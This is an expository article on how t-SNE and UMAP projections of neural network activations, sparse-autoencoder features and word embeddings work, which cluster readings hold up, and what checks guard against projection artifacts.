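# What t-SNE and UMAP Pictures Have Shown About the Inside of Neural Networks, and Which Readings Held Up

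## What is being mapped, and how t-SNE and UMAP draw the map

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) are algorithms that draw data with hundreds or thousands of coordinates as a flat scatterplot. Both aim to put two points close together on the plane if they lie close together in the original space, the high-dimensional space that the data come from. The resulting layout is a projection. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the older method, and McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, added the other ten years later.

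Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP maps to look at gene activity in single cells. Researchers who study neural networks use them to look at the lists of numbers a network computes, to try to see what it has learned. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) collects about fifty examples of this second use and calls the two methods the de facto standard for it. The maps can mislead, and how far to trust one depends on what its points represent and how the algorithm placed them.

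### What a point stands for

In October 2023 the AI company Anthropic published an interactive UMAP map of 4,608 points to accompany *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies a very small transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer and 512 neurons in the part examined. Each point on the map represents a direction in a 512-dimensional space, not a word or a neuron. Getting from the model to that direction takes two steps.

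The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the 512 neurons output a list of 512 numbers called an activation vector. More generally, an activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer of a network produces for one input, or for one position in it. Language model researchers also call it a hidden state.

The second step uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds up one direction for each active feature:

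x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls the decoder direction. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Arabic script, and an SAE models it as a direction in activation space. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero.

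Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors. The map's 4,608 points are the features of two dictionaries, one with 512 features and one with 4,096. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three much larger dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token.

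To draw a map of decoder vectors, UMAP needs a distance between them. Bricken and colleagues give every decoder vector length 1, so the vectors differ only in direction. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which for vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine distance used for the map is 1 minus this number. (For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.) Neighbouring points on a faithful map are therefore features that add nearly the same thing to the rebuilt activation. The decoder vectors alone do not show whether those features are active on the same text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) still applies UMAP to the normalised decoder vectors of models that detect suicidal ideation, and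 describes this use as exploratory.

Older maps show other objects. A word vector is a single list of numbers for a word, the same in every sentence. McInnes and colleagues tested UMAP on a well-known collection of word vectors made with the program word2vec, which covers 3 million words and phrases from Google News and gives each one 300 coordinates. Maps of activation vectors usually have one point for each input, such as an image, at a chosen layer. Activation atlases of image classifiers also start from activation vectors. In a language model, researchers can also take the activation vector at the position of one word. This is a context-dependent word vector, so "bank" has a different vector in each sentence.

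What can go wrong before projection depends on the kind of object being mapped. Researchers who map activation vectors or context-dependent word vectors must choose which images or sentences to use, and a cluster may reflect that choice. Plotting decoder vectors requires no such choice, but the map still depends on how training shaped the SAE's dictionary.

### t-SNE

t-SNE uses only the distances between points, so an example on a line shows how it works as well as one in 512 dimensions. Take four points: A at 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 10.

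The algorithm first turns distances into probabilities. It centres a Gaussian bell curve on each point i and asks how likely a draw from the other points would be to yield j, if nearer points were likelier in proportion to the height of the curve:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where d(i,j) is the distance in the original space and the sum runs over all points k other than i. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The user sets a single number, the perplexity, and t-SNE searches for the width at which the probabilities around each point have that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i). If m neighbours have equal probability and the rest have none, it is exactly m, so it works as a smooth count of neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

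With four points, a perplexity of 2 is reasonable. For A, the search ends at a width of about 3.1. The Gaussian heights are then 0.949 for B, 0.626 for C and 0.006 for D, and dividing each by their sum gives p(B|A) = 0.60, p(C|A) = 0.40 and p(D|A) = 0.004. D's nearest neighbour is 7 units away, but its probabilities must have the same perplexity. Its width is about 3.3, which gives p(C|D) = 0.76, p(B|D) = 0.17 and p(A|D) = 0.07. p(D|C), by contrast, is only 0.006.

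t-SNE removes this asymmetry by averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points n:

p(ij) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

The result is one probability distribution over all ordered pairs. p(ij) is 0.096 both for A and C, which are 3 apart, and for C and D, which are 7 apart. The averaging guarantees every point a total similarity of more than 1/(2n), so that an outlier still has some influence on where it ends up. D's total is 0.126, just above the floor of 0.125. But the similarities no longer preserve absolute distance, even before any points are placed on the plane.

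On the plane t-SNE uses a different curve. If yᵢ and yⱼ are the map positions of two points, their similarity is

q(ij) = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all pairs. This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, hence the t in the name, and its tail is much heavier than a Gaussian's. With the bell curve exp(−d²) that the predecessor method SNE used on the plane, similarity falls to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of 2.1. With the t-distribution this takes a distance of nearly 10.

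The extra room matters because a plane has much less space than higher dimensions do. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling a disc's radius multiplies its area by only 4. Ten dimensions can also hold 11 equidistant points, compared with three on a plane. The map therefore does not have enough room to keep all the points that are moderately far from i at a moderate distance. SNE placed them too far out, and their many weak pulls squeezed everything toward the centre. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. The heavy tail lets moderate distances in the original space become long ones on the map without a penalty, so gaps can open between groups.

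What remains is to move the map points until the q's match the p's. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(ij) ln( p(ij) / q(ij) )

For a single pair of points, this measure penalises separating true neighbours more heavily than placing distant points together. Since the p's and the q's both sum to 1, we can write each pair's share of the total as p ln(p/q) − p + q, which is never negative. If two true neighbours have p = s and the map separates them so widely that q = s/100, their share is about 3.6s. If two distant points have p = s/100 and the map places them so close that q = s, their share is about 0.94s. Moving true neighbours still further apart raises the penalty without limit, because the logarithm keeps growing, whereas the penalty for placing distant points too close never exceeds their q. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe this smaller penalty as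 wasted probability mass. It can still add up when two large clusters overlap, because every pair of distant points incurs it, and t-SNE pushes such points apart more strongly than SNE did.

Gradient descent does the moving. Starting from a small random cloud, t-SNE computes for each map point how the cost changes with its position:

∂KL/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (p(ij) − q(ij)) (yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

and moves the point a little way downhill. Where p exceeds q the pair attracts, and where q exceeds p it repels. The original version took 1,000 such steps and multiplied all p's by 4 during the first 50. This trick, early exaggeration, makes tight clumps form early, with empty space between them through which they can still move. Van der Maaten and Hinton tried the method on 6,000 images of handwritten digits and got an almost perfect separation of the ten digits. They used the labels only to colour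 the points, so the grouping came from the pixels.

### UMAP

McInnes and colleagues derive UMAP from Riemannian geometry and algebraic topology, but they also describe its computation more plainly as building a weighted graph and then laying it out on the plane.

The graph links each point to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the setting n_neighbors, 15 by default. For point i, let ρᵢ be the distance to the nearest neighbour. The link from i to a neighbour j gets the weight

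w(i→j) = exp( −(d(i,j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ )

and UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the weights of the k links add up to log₂ k. Subtracting ρᵢ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of exactly 1, however far away it is. The theory behind this assumes that the data spread evenly over some curved surface; where they look sparse, UMAP in effect stretches the ruler.

The remote point D shows the consequence. Its distances to C, B and A are 7, 9 and 10, which exceed the nearest distance by 0, 2 and 3. With k = 3, the weights must sum to log₂ 3, or 1.585, so σ is about 1.98 and the weights are 1 for C, 0.36 for B and 0.22 for A. The link from C to D has a weight of only 0.05. UMAP treats the two weights as probabilities and calculates the probability that at least one of the two links exists, w + w′ − ww′, which is 1 for C and D.

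| Pair | Distance in the original space | t-SNE similarity p(ij) | UMAP edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.145 | 1.00 |
| B–C | 2 | 0.133 | 1.00 |
| A–C | 3 | 0.096 | 0.78 |
| C–D | 7 | 0.096 | 1.00 |
| B–D | 9 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| A–D | 10 | 0.009 | 0.26 |

UMAP thus connects C and D, which are 7 apart, as strongly as A and B, which are 1 apart. It also connects C more strongly to D than to A, although A is less than half as far away. In both methods, the values computed from a single point fall with distance, but combining the two values for each pair, one computed from each point, can change that order. The combined values give little information about how far apart two points are.

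UMAP starts the layout from a rough arrangement computed from the graph. It then goes through the edges repeatedly, choosing heavier ones more often. Each time, it pulls the two ends of an edge together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly drawn points, five by default. The min_dist setting controls how tightly points may pack on the plane, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic. They treat n_neighbors as a real trade-off between fine detail, which small values bring out, and the large-scale picture, which large values preserve. Perplexity has the same role in t-SNE, so this report calls both settings neighbourhood size. Bricken and colleagues used an n_neighbors of 15 and a min_dist of 0.05 for their 4,608 features.

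### One spectrum of attraction and repulsion

The two algorithms look very different as written, and they can produce rather different pictures of the same data. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) wrote both in one notation, which splits each point's movement into a pull toward its neighbours and a push away from other points. They then tested which differences between the methods matter. The weights mattered surprisingly little, since the maps stayed almost the same when either method's weights were replaced with a yes or no for whether one point is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours.

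The map's appearance depends heavily on the balance between the two forces. Böhm and colleagues mapped 70,000 handwritten digits with t-SNE, multiplying the attraction by different factors. Ordinary t-SNE, with a factor of 1, gave ten clusters with little white space between them. At a factor of 4, the clusters shrank, the white space grew, and digits with similar shapes gathered into two larger groups, one of 4, 7 and 9 and the other of 3, 5 and 8. At a factor of 30, all the clusters had joined up. UMAP's map of the digits resembles t-SNE's at a factor of about 4.

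Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with Contrastive Learning*, explained why. In t-SNE, the normalising sum Z depends on the layout and is typically 50 to 100 times the number of points. They proved that sampling a few random points for repulsion, as UMAP does, amounts to replacing Z with a fixed constant: the number of pairs of points divided by the number of random samples per edge. For 70,000 digits, that constant is about 490 million, whereas t-SNE's Z would be roughly 3.5 to 7 million. Map similarities have to rise to match the larger constant, which forces neighbours much closer together and produces the compact islands of a typical UMAP plot.

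Damrich and colleagues then built a version of the algorithm in which the user sets the constant. Its maps closely resemble t-SNE's at t-SNE's value and UMAP's at UMAP's value, and they vary continuously between and beyond those values. Stronger repulsion brings out separate clusters and keeps more of each point's true neighbours beside it, while stronger attraction shows continuous transitions better. The width of the gap around a cluster depends partly on the program, so it is weak evidence about the network. Neither end of the range is the correct one, and Damrich and colleagues recommend looking at several maps along it before interpreting any of them.

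### PCA, a projection with exact guarantees

Principal component analysis (PCA), a method from the early twentieth century, is a useful contrast. It finds the axis along which the data vary most, then the axis of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A PCA map plots the data along the first two or three axes. As de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more of the variance, and a standard matrix computation finds the solution exactly.

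A reader of a PCA map can therefore make exact statements about the original data. The two axes hold a known share of the variance, say 40 per cent, and each map coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the original coordinates. Because PCA projects the points perpendicularly onto a plane, it can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two points are at least as far apart in the original space as they are on the map. For the four points on the line, the first axis holds all the variance, and PCA preserves the gaps of 1, 2 and 7. A UMAP plot does not support comparable statements. Draganov and Dohn conclude that one can say little with confidence about the data behind such a plot.

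But PCA shows fine structure less well. If the data lie on a curved surface, projecting them onto a plane can put distant parts of the surface on top of each other, and in activation vectors with hundreds of coordinates the first two axes may capture only a small part of the variance. Van der Maaten and Hinton built t-SNE for such cases, where keeping similar points together matters more than keeping dissimilar ones apart. Researchers often use the two methods in sequence. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their data to 30 dimensions with PCA, which saves time and removes some noise, and Böhm and colleagues reduced the digit images from 784 dimensions to 50. t-SNE then computes neighbours from the reduced vectors, after PCA has discarded the directions of least variance.

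## How a map can invent or hide structure, and how to check it

A projection artifact is a pattern that appears on the map but not in the original space, or the reverse. Some artifacts come from poor settings, but the most important one follows from the t-SNE formulas and occurs at every perplexity.

### Adding a constant to every distance

Suppose that every squared distance in a dataset grows by the same constant C. The height of the Gaussian curve around point i then becomes

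exp(−(d(i,j)² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) is the same for every j. It multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term of the sum in the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities stay the same at every width σᵢ, so the perplexity search finds the same width and t-SNE receives the same input as before.

From the same random start, t-SNE can draw the same map of two strong clusters and of two barely distinguishable ones. For example, two groups of points might have squared distances of 1 within a group and 4 between groups, so that points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 96 to every squared distance changes the distances to 9.85 and 10, a difference of only 1.5 per cent. But at a Gaussian width of 1, a neighbour from the same group is about 4.5 times as likely as one from the other group in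 both datasets, so t-SNE draws the same map.

Such a shift happens if each point gains an extra component of length about 6.93, perpendicular to the original data and to every other point's extra component. By Pythagoras, each squared distance then grows by 48 + 48 = 96. Independent noise in many dimensions has nearly this effect, because random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equally long. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances became more alike, but the map hardly changed. They grant that this can be useful, because it filters out noise that would otherwise hide a real grouping. But a reader cannot tell from the map whether the grouping accounts for most of the distance between points or almost none of it.

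UMAP's weights similarly stay the same when a constant is added to every plain distance, because they depend on d(i,j) − ρᵢ and both terms rise by the same amount. In the earlier example of four points on a line, moving the remote point D from 10 to 110 would add 100 to each of its distances and leave the weights computed from it unchanged. A constant added to the squared distances does not cancel exactly in UMAP. When Bergam and colleagues added one to single-cell data, the clusters moved on the map but looked much the same.

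The two properties coincide for maps of decoder vectors, because the cosine distance between vectors of length 1 is half their squared Euclidean distance. Suppose one feature's 15 nearest neighbours have cosine similarities to it between 0.9 and 0.7, and another feature's have similarities between 0.3 and 0.1, with the same spacing. UMAP computes the same weights for both. The two neighbourhoods can look equally tight on the map, even though the first feature's neighbours point in nearly the same direction as it does and the second feature's neighbours are not far from perpendicular to it.

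### Two theorems about t-SNE

Bergam and colleagues express the effect on clusters using the silhouette score, a common measure of cluster strength. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The dataset's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for compact, widely separated clusters and 0 for clusters with no separation. In the example above, the shift lowers it from 0.5 to 0.015.

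Their theorem applies to any set of n points that falls into two or more clusters of at least two points each and has a well-defined silhouette score S. For every ε above 0 and up to 1, another set of n points has a score of only ε·S but exactly the same stationary t-SNE layouts at every perplexity from 1 to n − 1. In a stationary layout the gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves every point in place. A corollary shows that, for two clusters of equal size with at least four points in all, the same map, with a perfect score of 1, is a stationary layout for datasets of every score between 0 and 1.

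The second dataset, which Bergam and colleagues call an impostor, may need as many as n − 1 dimensions for n points. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells with 50 coordinates each. Its clusters are far weaker than those in the real data, but the two maps are nearly indistinguishable. The match is no longer exact if the data are first reduced with PCA, but they still found similar maps for datasets with very different cluster strengths.

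An impostor keeps the order of all distances, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbours. The theorem is therefore about how strong the clusters are. Some grouping does exist in the data, but it can be too faint to be meaningful. Bergam and colleagues also prove that every stationary map t-SNE can make can be produced from data arbitrarily close to perfect equidistance. When they changed the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by at most 1 per cent, they got strikingly different maps. Earlier proofs, which they cite, do guarantee that round clusters appear as clusters on the map if they are separated well enough.

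The other theorem limits how far an outlier can sit from the rest of a t-SNE map. A map's outlier number is the width of the widest empty strip that separates one point from all the rest, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than that). For any dataset of n > 2 points and any perplexity from 1 to n − 1, a stationary t-SNE map has an outlier number of at most 3.266, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. The bound holds because each point's similarities in the original space add up to at least 1/(2n). If a point lay too far out on the map, its similarities there would add up to less than this, and the resulting attraction would pull it back.

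In practice the limit is much lower, and Bergam and colleagues seldom saw an outlier number above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP also suppresses outliers and tends to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE leaves them at the edge.

A few badly placed points can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall mean. In that many dimensions, most points are closer to the mean than to any other point in their cluster, so the added point became their nearest neighbour, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. They repeated the attack on 2,225 BBC news articles, represented as 1,024-dimensional vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points between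 the clusters halved the map's silhouette score for the five news topics, whereas adding 1,100 remote outliers did not damage the clusters. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could considerably change the shapes of its clusters.

### Equal distances on a plane

No algorithm can avoid some distortion. Ten perpendicular vectors of length 1 are all √2 apart, but a plane can hold only three equidistant points. On any flat map of the ten, the largest distance is at least twice the smallest, so some pairs will look more closely related than others even though all are equally far apart. With more such vectors, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance on the map grows roughly with the square root of their number, even in the best possible layout.

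Real data contain many groups of points that are all about equally far apart. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) found more than 2.5 million such groups, each of three to eight cells, in gene activity data from mouse embryos. UMAP scattered the cells in the same way whether a group's cells were originally close together or far apart. Across this dataset and one of mouse neurons, the ratio of largest to smallest distance within a group was 4 to 200 times as high on the map as in the original data.

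### Planes, rolls and overlapping clouds

Synthetic data make a map easier to judge because the true structure is known. Draganov and Dohn mapped a flat sheet of points in three dimensions, then the same sheet with a line of points sticking out at right angles, then the sheet with heavy-tailed noise in the third dimension. PCA and Isomap, a classical method that preserves distances measured along the neighbour graph, showed both changes. UMAP's map stayed the same. UMAP scales distances separately for each point, which helps explain this result, since a point that noise moves far from the sheet still gets a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour.

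They also found the opposite failure, in which UMAP's map changes although the shape of the data does not. A Swiss roll is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and a good map would unroll it. Draganov and Dohn added 10 and then 20 points on the surface of the roll, which left its shape unchanged. PCA and Isomap gave the same picture each time, but UMAP drew a markedly different one. (Extra points also change UMAP's random sampling, so it would take repeated runs on the unchanged roll to tell how much of the difference the points themselves cause.) Chari and Pachter found that UMAP broke the roll into separate islands at some neighbourhood sizes. The roll is a synthetic shape, but Draganov and Dohn report similar trouble with a network in training, where colleagues could pick out the least accurate version from its maps only about half the time.

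In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) study how a continuous cloud turns into separate islands on a map. They freeze a finished map, add one new point to the original data and calculate where on the map it would go. As the new point moves steadily from one cluster to another in the original space, its place on the map can jump, though one would expect it to move steadily too. With 500 points from two overlapping clouds and a perplexity of 50, t-SNE pushed the points in the overlap to the borders of the two clusters, which made the clouds look more distinct than they were. At a perplexity of 5, it broke the clouds into many small clumps in arbitrary places.

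Liu and colleagues also saw the first effect in vectors from an image classifier, where t-SNE placed pictures with ambiguous content inside clearly separated clusters. They propose scoring each point by how far it moves on the map when its original vector changes moderately. The higher the score, the less a reader should trust the point's apparent cluster membership. They recommend a higher perplexity to counter the small clumps, and a second score to help choose it.

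### Where the layout starts

Gradient descent starts from an initial layout, which largely determines the large-scale arrangement of the map. *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (Kobak and Linderman, 2021) demonstrated this with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both produced a circle when they started from an informative layout. t-SNE started from the first two PCA axes, and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, its default graph-based method. The forces that move the points act mainly between close neighbours, so they can straighten a short stretch of the circle but do little to untie a knot.

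Kobak and Linderman were replying to a widely read comparison by Becht and colleagues, who had concluded that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE. In that comparison, UMAP had started from Laplacian eigenmaps and t-SNE from random positions. Kobak and Linderman ran both methods from both kinds of start. These are the correlations for one of the three single-cell datasets:

| Method and start | Distances on the map and in the original space | Coordinates in maps of a subsample and of all the data |
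|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The points' starting positions matter far more than the choice of algorithm. Even informative starting positions don't guarantee that the map preserves distances. On one dataset, no combination of starting positions and algorithm raised the correlation between distances in the map and distances in the original data above 0.30.

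*ActUp* (2023) supports the finding, reporting that neither t-SNE nor UMAP unrolls a Swiss roll of 10,000 points without the Laplacian start. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. The Laplacian start already lies near the minimum of a simplified version of UMAP's loss, and the later steps mostly refine it locally. Not every informative start works as well. In the examples in *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025), UMAP kept the large-scale structure with the Laplacian start but lost it with PCA.

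In a map of a network, the position of one cluster relative to a distant one depends heavily on where the points were placed at the start. Many papers include t-SNE maps without describing how this initial placement was chosen.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about these maps more openly than researchers who study neural networks do. Chari and Pachter consider the maps counterproductive even for exploring data. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map and in the original space, then measured the Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is 1 minus the fraction of all the listed cells that appear on both. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also predicted each cell's type or experimental condition from its 50 nearest neighbours, and the predictions were consistently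 worse on the map than in higher-dimensional versions of the data.

Chari and Pachter's best-known argument uses a map shaped like an elephant. They trained a network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen outline while keeping some of the distances between them. They then measured how well a map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant map did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They argued that if an elephant is as faithful as a UMAP plot, the shapes in the plot are arbitrary.

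Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve, and a plain PCA map scored better on them than all the others. They instead measured how often a cell's 10 nearest neighbours on the map are of the same type. This was above 90 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. The share of a cell's nearest neighbours in the original data that were still its nearest neighbours on the map was above 15 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5 per cent for the other two.

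The cell types used in this reply came from clustering, which may favour methods that draw clusters, so Lause and colleagues also simulated data with known types and got the same ranking. Their reply addresses only the elephant-shaped embedding, not the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Chari and Pachter concede that the maps can reflect the "broader strokes" of the data, such as distances between cell types. Lause and colleagues concede that the maps distort distances, and that researchers should not trust them blindly, use them for further quantitative analysis, or accept any insight from them without confirming it in the high-dimensional data. Even by their numbers, the maps lost more than 60 per cent of the exact neighbours. The replacements were usually of the same type, so a map can place a point in the right group but put the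 wrong points closest to it.

Researchers still disagree about whether such a map is a good place to start. De Bodt and 20 coauthors, including Kobak and McInnes, defend the maps as a source of hypotheses to test afterwards. They cite a map of paper abstracts that revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. They add that clustering algorithms attract less criticism but arguably distort data even more, by forcing every point into a discrete group.

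Lause and colleagues report that the silhouette score of the cell types was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original space. They attribute this to the poor quality of distances in high dimensions, which a map is better off not preserving. Bergam and colleagues' theorem suggests another possible explanation, which is that the method exaggerates clusters. The labels can show that the groups are real, but the width of the gaps on the map does not show how distinct they are.

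### Checks outside the map

Neighbour overlap is the share of a point's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its k nearest neighbours on the map. Suppose a point's five nearest neighbours are a, b, c, d and e in the original space and a, b, f, g and h on the map. Two of the five are on both lists, so the overlap is 0.4. (The Jaccard distance for the same lists is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, which can look like a worse result.) Averaging the overlap over all points gives a score for the whole map. If n points were arranged at random, the expected overlap would be k/(n − 1), which is 0.3 per cent for 15 neighbours among 4,608 points. An overlap of 20 per cent would be about 60 times the chance level, even though four out of five neighbours would be wrong.

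This check cannot detect the constant shift, because the shift does not change the order of neighbours. Detecting it requires comparing the actual distances or cosine similarities within and between the supposed groups, for instance with a silhouette score in the original space.

A classifier can test whether the groups that a map appears to show are separable in the original space. A researcher fits a simple classifier, such as a linear one, to some of the labelled vectors and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy for groups that overlap on the map means that the map hid a distinction. The held-out vectors are essential because, in 512 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any 300 points, whatever their labels. Even on held-out vectors, high accuracy shows only that some boundary exists, not that the groups form compact clusters with empty space between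 them.

Shuffled labels provide a baseline for such results. The researcher randomly shuffles the labels among the vectors and repeats the same measurement, many times over. If 20 points carry two labels, ten each, a point's nearest neighbour will share its label by chance 9 times out of 19 on average. A real association has to exceed the range that the shuffles produce. Shuffling the colours on a finished map tests only whether the labels go with the positions, not whether the gaps on the map are genuine.

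The corresponding control for a map of features is a map of random directions. The researcher replaces the learned decoder vectors with the same number of random vectors of the same length and draws the map with the same settings. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. Among 4,608 of them, a vector's nearest neighbour has a similarity of only about 0.16, yet UMAP gives that link the full weight of 1. Any clumps or filaments on this map come from the method and from chance, so the map of real features needs to show more structure than this one does.

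To check whether a pattern comes from training, a researcher can run the same inputs through an untrained network, which has the same design but keeps its random initial weights, and analyse its activation vectors in the same way. Pictures with similar colours, or sentences with many words in common, may lie close together even in the untrained network. A pattern that appears in both networks is not evidence of learning, even if the map shows it accurately, so a better projection can't replace this control.

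One check is to run the projection several times with different random seeds. Clusters that merge, split or change neighbours between runs are a poor basis for a claim, but stable results can still be wrong. UMAP by default computes its starting layout from the data, so its runs tend to share a large-scale arrangement whether or not it is correct, and *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) found that UMAP maps from random starts were consistently poor. A stricter check also varies the starting layout, the neighbourhood size and the sample of points. Testing whether the vectors themselves would come out the same way requires retraining the network or the sparse autoencoder with a new seed.

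## Maps of word embeddings

A word embedding, or word vector, is the same in every sentence that uses the word. In the 2010s, t-SNE maps of word embeddings became standard evidence that a network groups words by meaning. In *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings*, Liu, Bremer and colleagues (2018) describe t-SNE as the most common way to visualise word embeddings. They add that language researchers often use the maps to confirm or reject intuitions about the vectors without considering the distortion in the maps.

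### How a word gets its vector

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented the methods behind word2vec, which could learn good word vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. The best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, slides a window along the text and trains each word's vector to predict the words around it.

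Every word has two vectors, a word vector w and a context vector c. Suppose the window contains "drank hot coffee", and the algorithm is processing the pair "coffee" and "drank". It also draws a few random words, often five, as examples of words that do not belong there. It then changes the vector of "coffee" by a small step η:

w ← w + η [ (1 − σ(w·c)) c − Σₛ σ(w·cₛ) cₛ ]

Here c is the context vector of "drank", the cₛ are the context vectors of the random words, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the estimated probability that a pair is real. The first term pulls "coffee" toward the context vector of "drank", and the sum pushes it away from those of the random words. "Tea" also occurs near "drank" and "hot", so training pulls its vector in similar directions, and it ends up close to "coffee". Researchers usually keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

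GloVe (Global Vectors for Word Representation) counts how often each pair of words occurs in the same window. It then fits the two sets of vectors so that w·c, plus one constant for each word, comes close to the logarithm of the count. Neither method uses a dictionary or any labels for meaning.

### What people saw on the early maps

In *Word representations* (2010), Turian, Ratinov and Bengio used word vectors as extra input for language-processing systems. A t-SNE map from their work had one region of numbers and another of jobs. In his essay *Visualizing Representations*, Christopher Olah observed on a similar map that neighbouring words tend to be related, and that there are larger areas for cities, food, body parts, feelings, relatives and verbs of travel. He also mentions analogies between words, but as a further property of the vectors, not as something visible on the map.

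By the end of 2016 anyone could make such a map in a browser. Google's *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (2016) announced a free tool with t-SNE, PCA and custom linear projections. Clicking on a word shows its nearest points and their distances, so readers can check the map against the vectors.

### Whether neighbours are related in meaning

Word-similarity tests check Olah's first observation without a map. People rate pairs of words for similarity, and researchers compute the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities of the words' vectors. The correlation is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky trained vectors on books from the 1990s and compared them with the MEN ratings. The correlation was 0.65 for skip-gram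 and 0.74 for a method that compresses a table of association scores between words.

The original space therefore does place related words near each other, but only in a loose sense of "related". Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained smaller vectors on Wikipedia text and got a correlation of 0.56 on MEN but only 0.28 on SimLex. SimLex ratings measure strict similarity, so "coffee" and "cup" score low although they often occur together. A word's neighbours can also be words that merely share its contexts. In Hamilton and colleagues' vectors for the 1990s, the nearest words to "wanting" were "wanted", "something", "wishing", "anything" and "anybody".

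The projection can also introduce errors. Liu, Bremer and colleagues drew a t-SNE map of more than 900 words and scored each word by how well the map preserved its original neighbours. The different types of noun formed compact groups, but the map badly distorted a region of verbs, adverbs and adjectives. In the team's experience, when a word appears far from its expected neighbourhood, the cause is more often the projection than the vectors. One of the language researchers they worked with said that users tend to blame the vectors.

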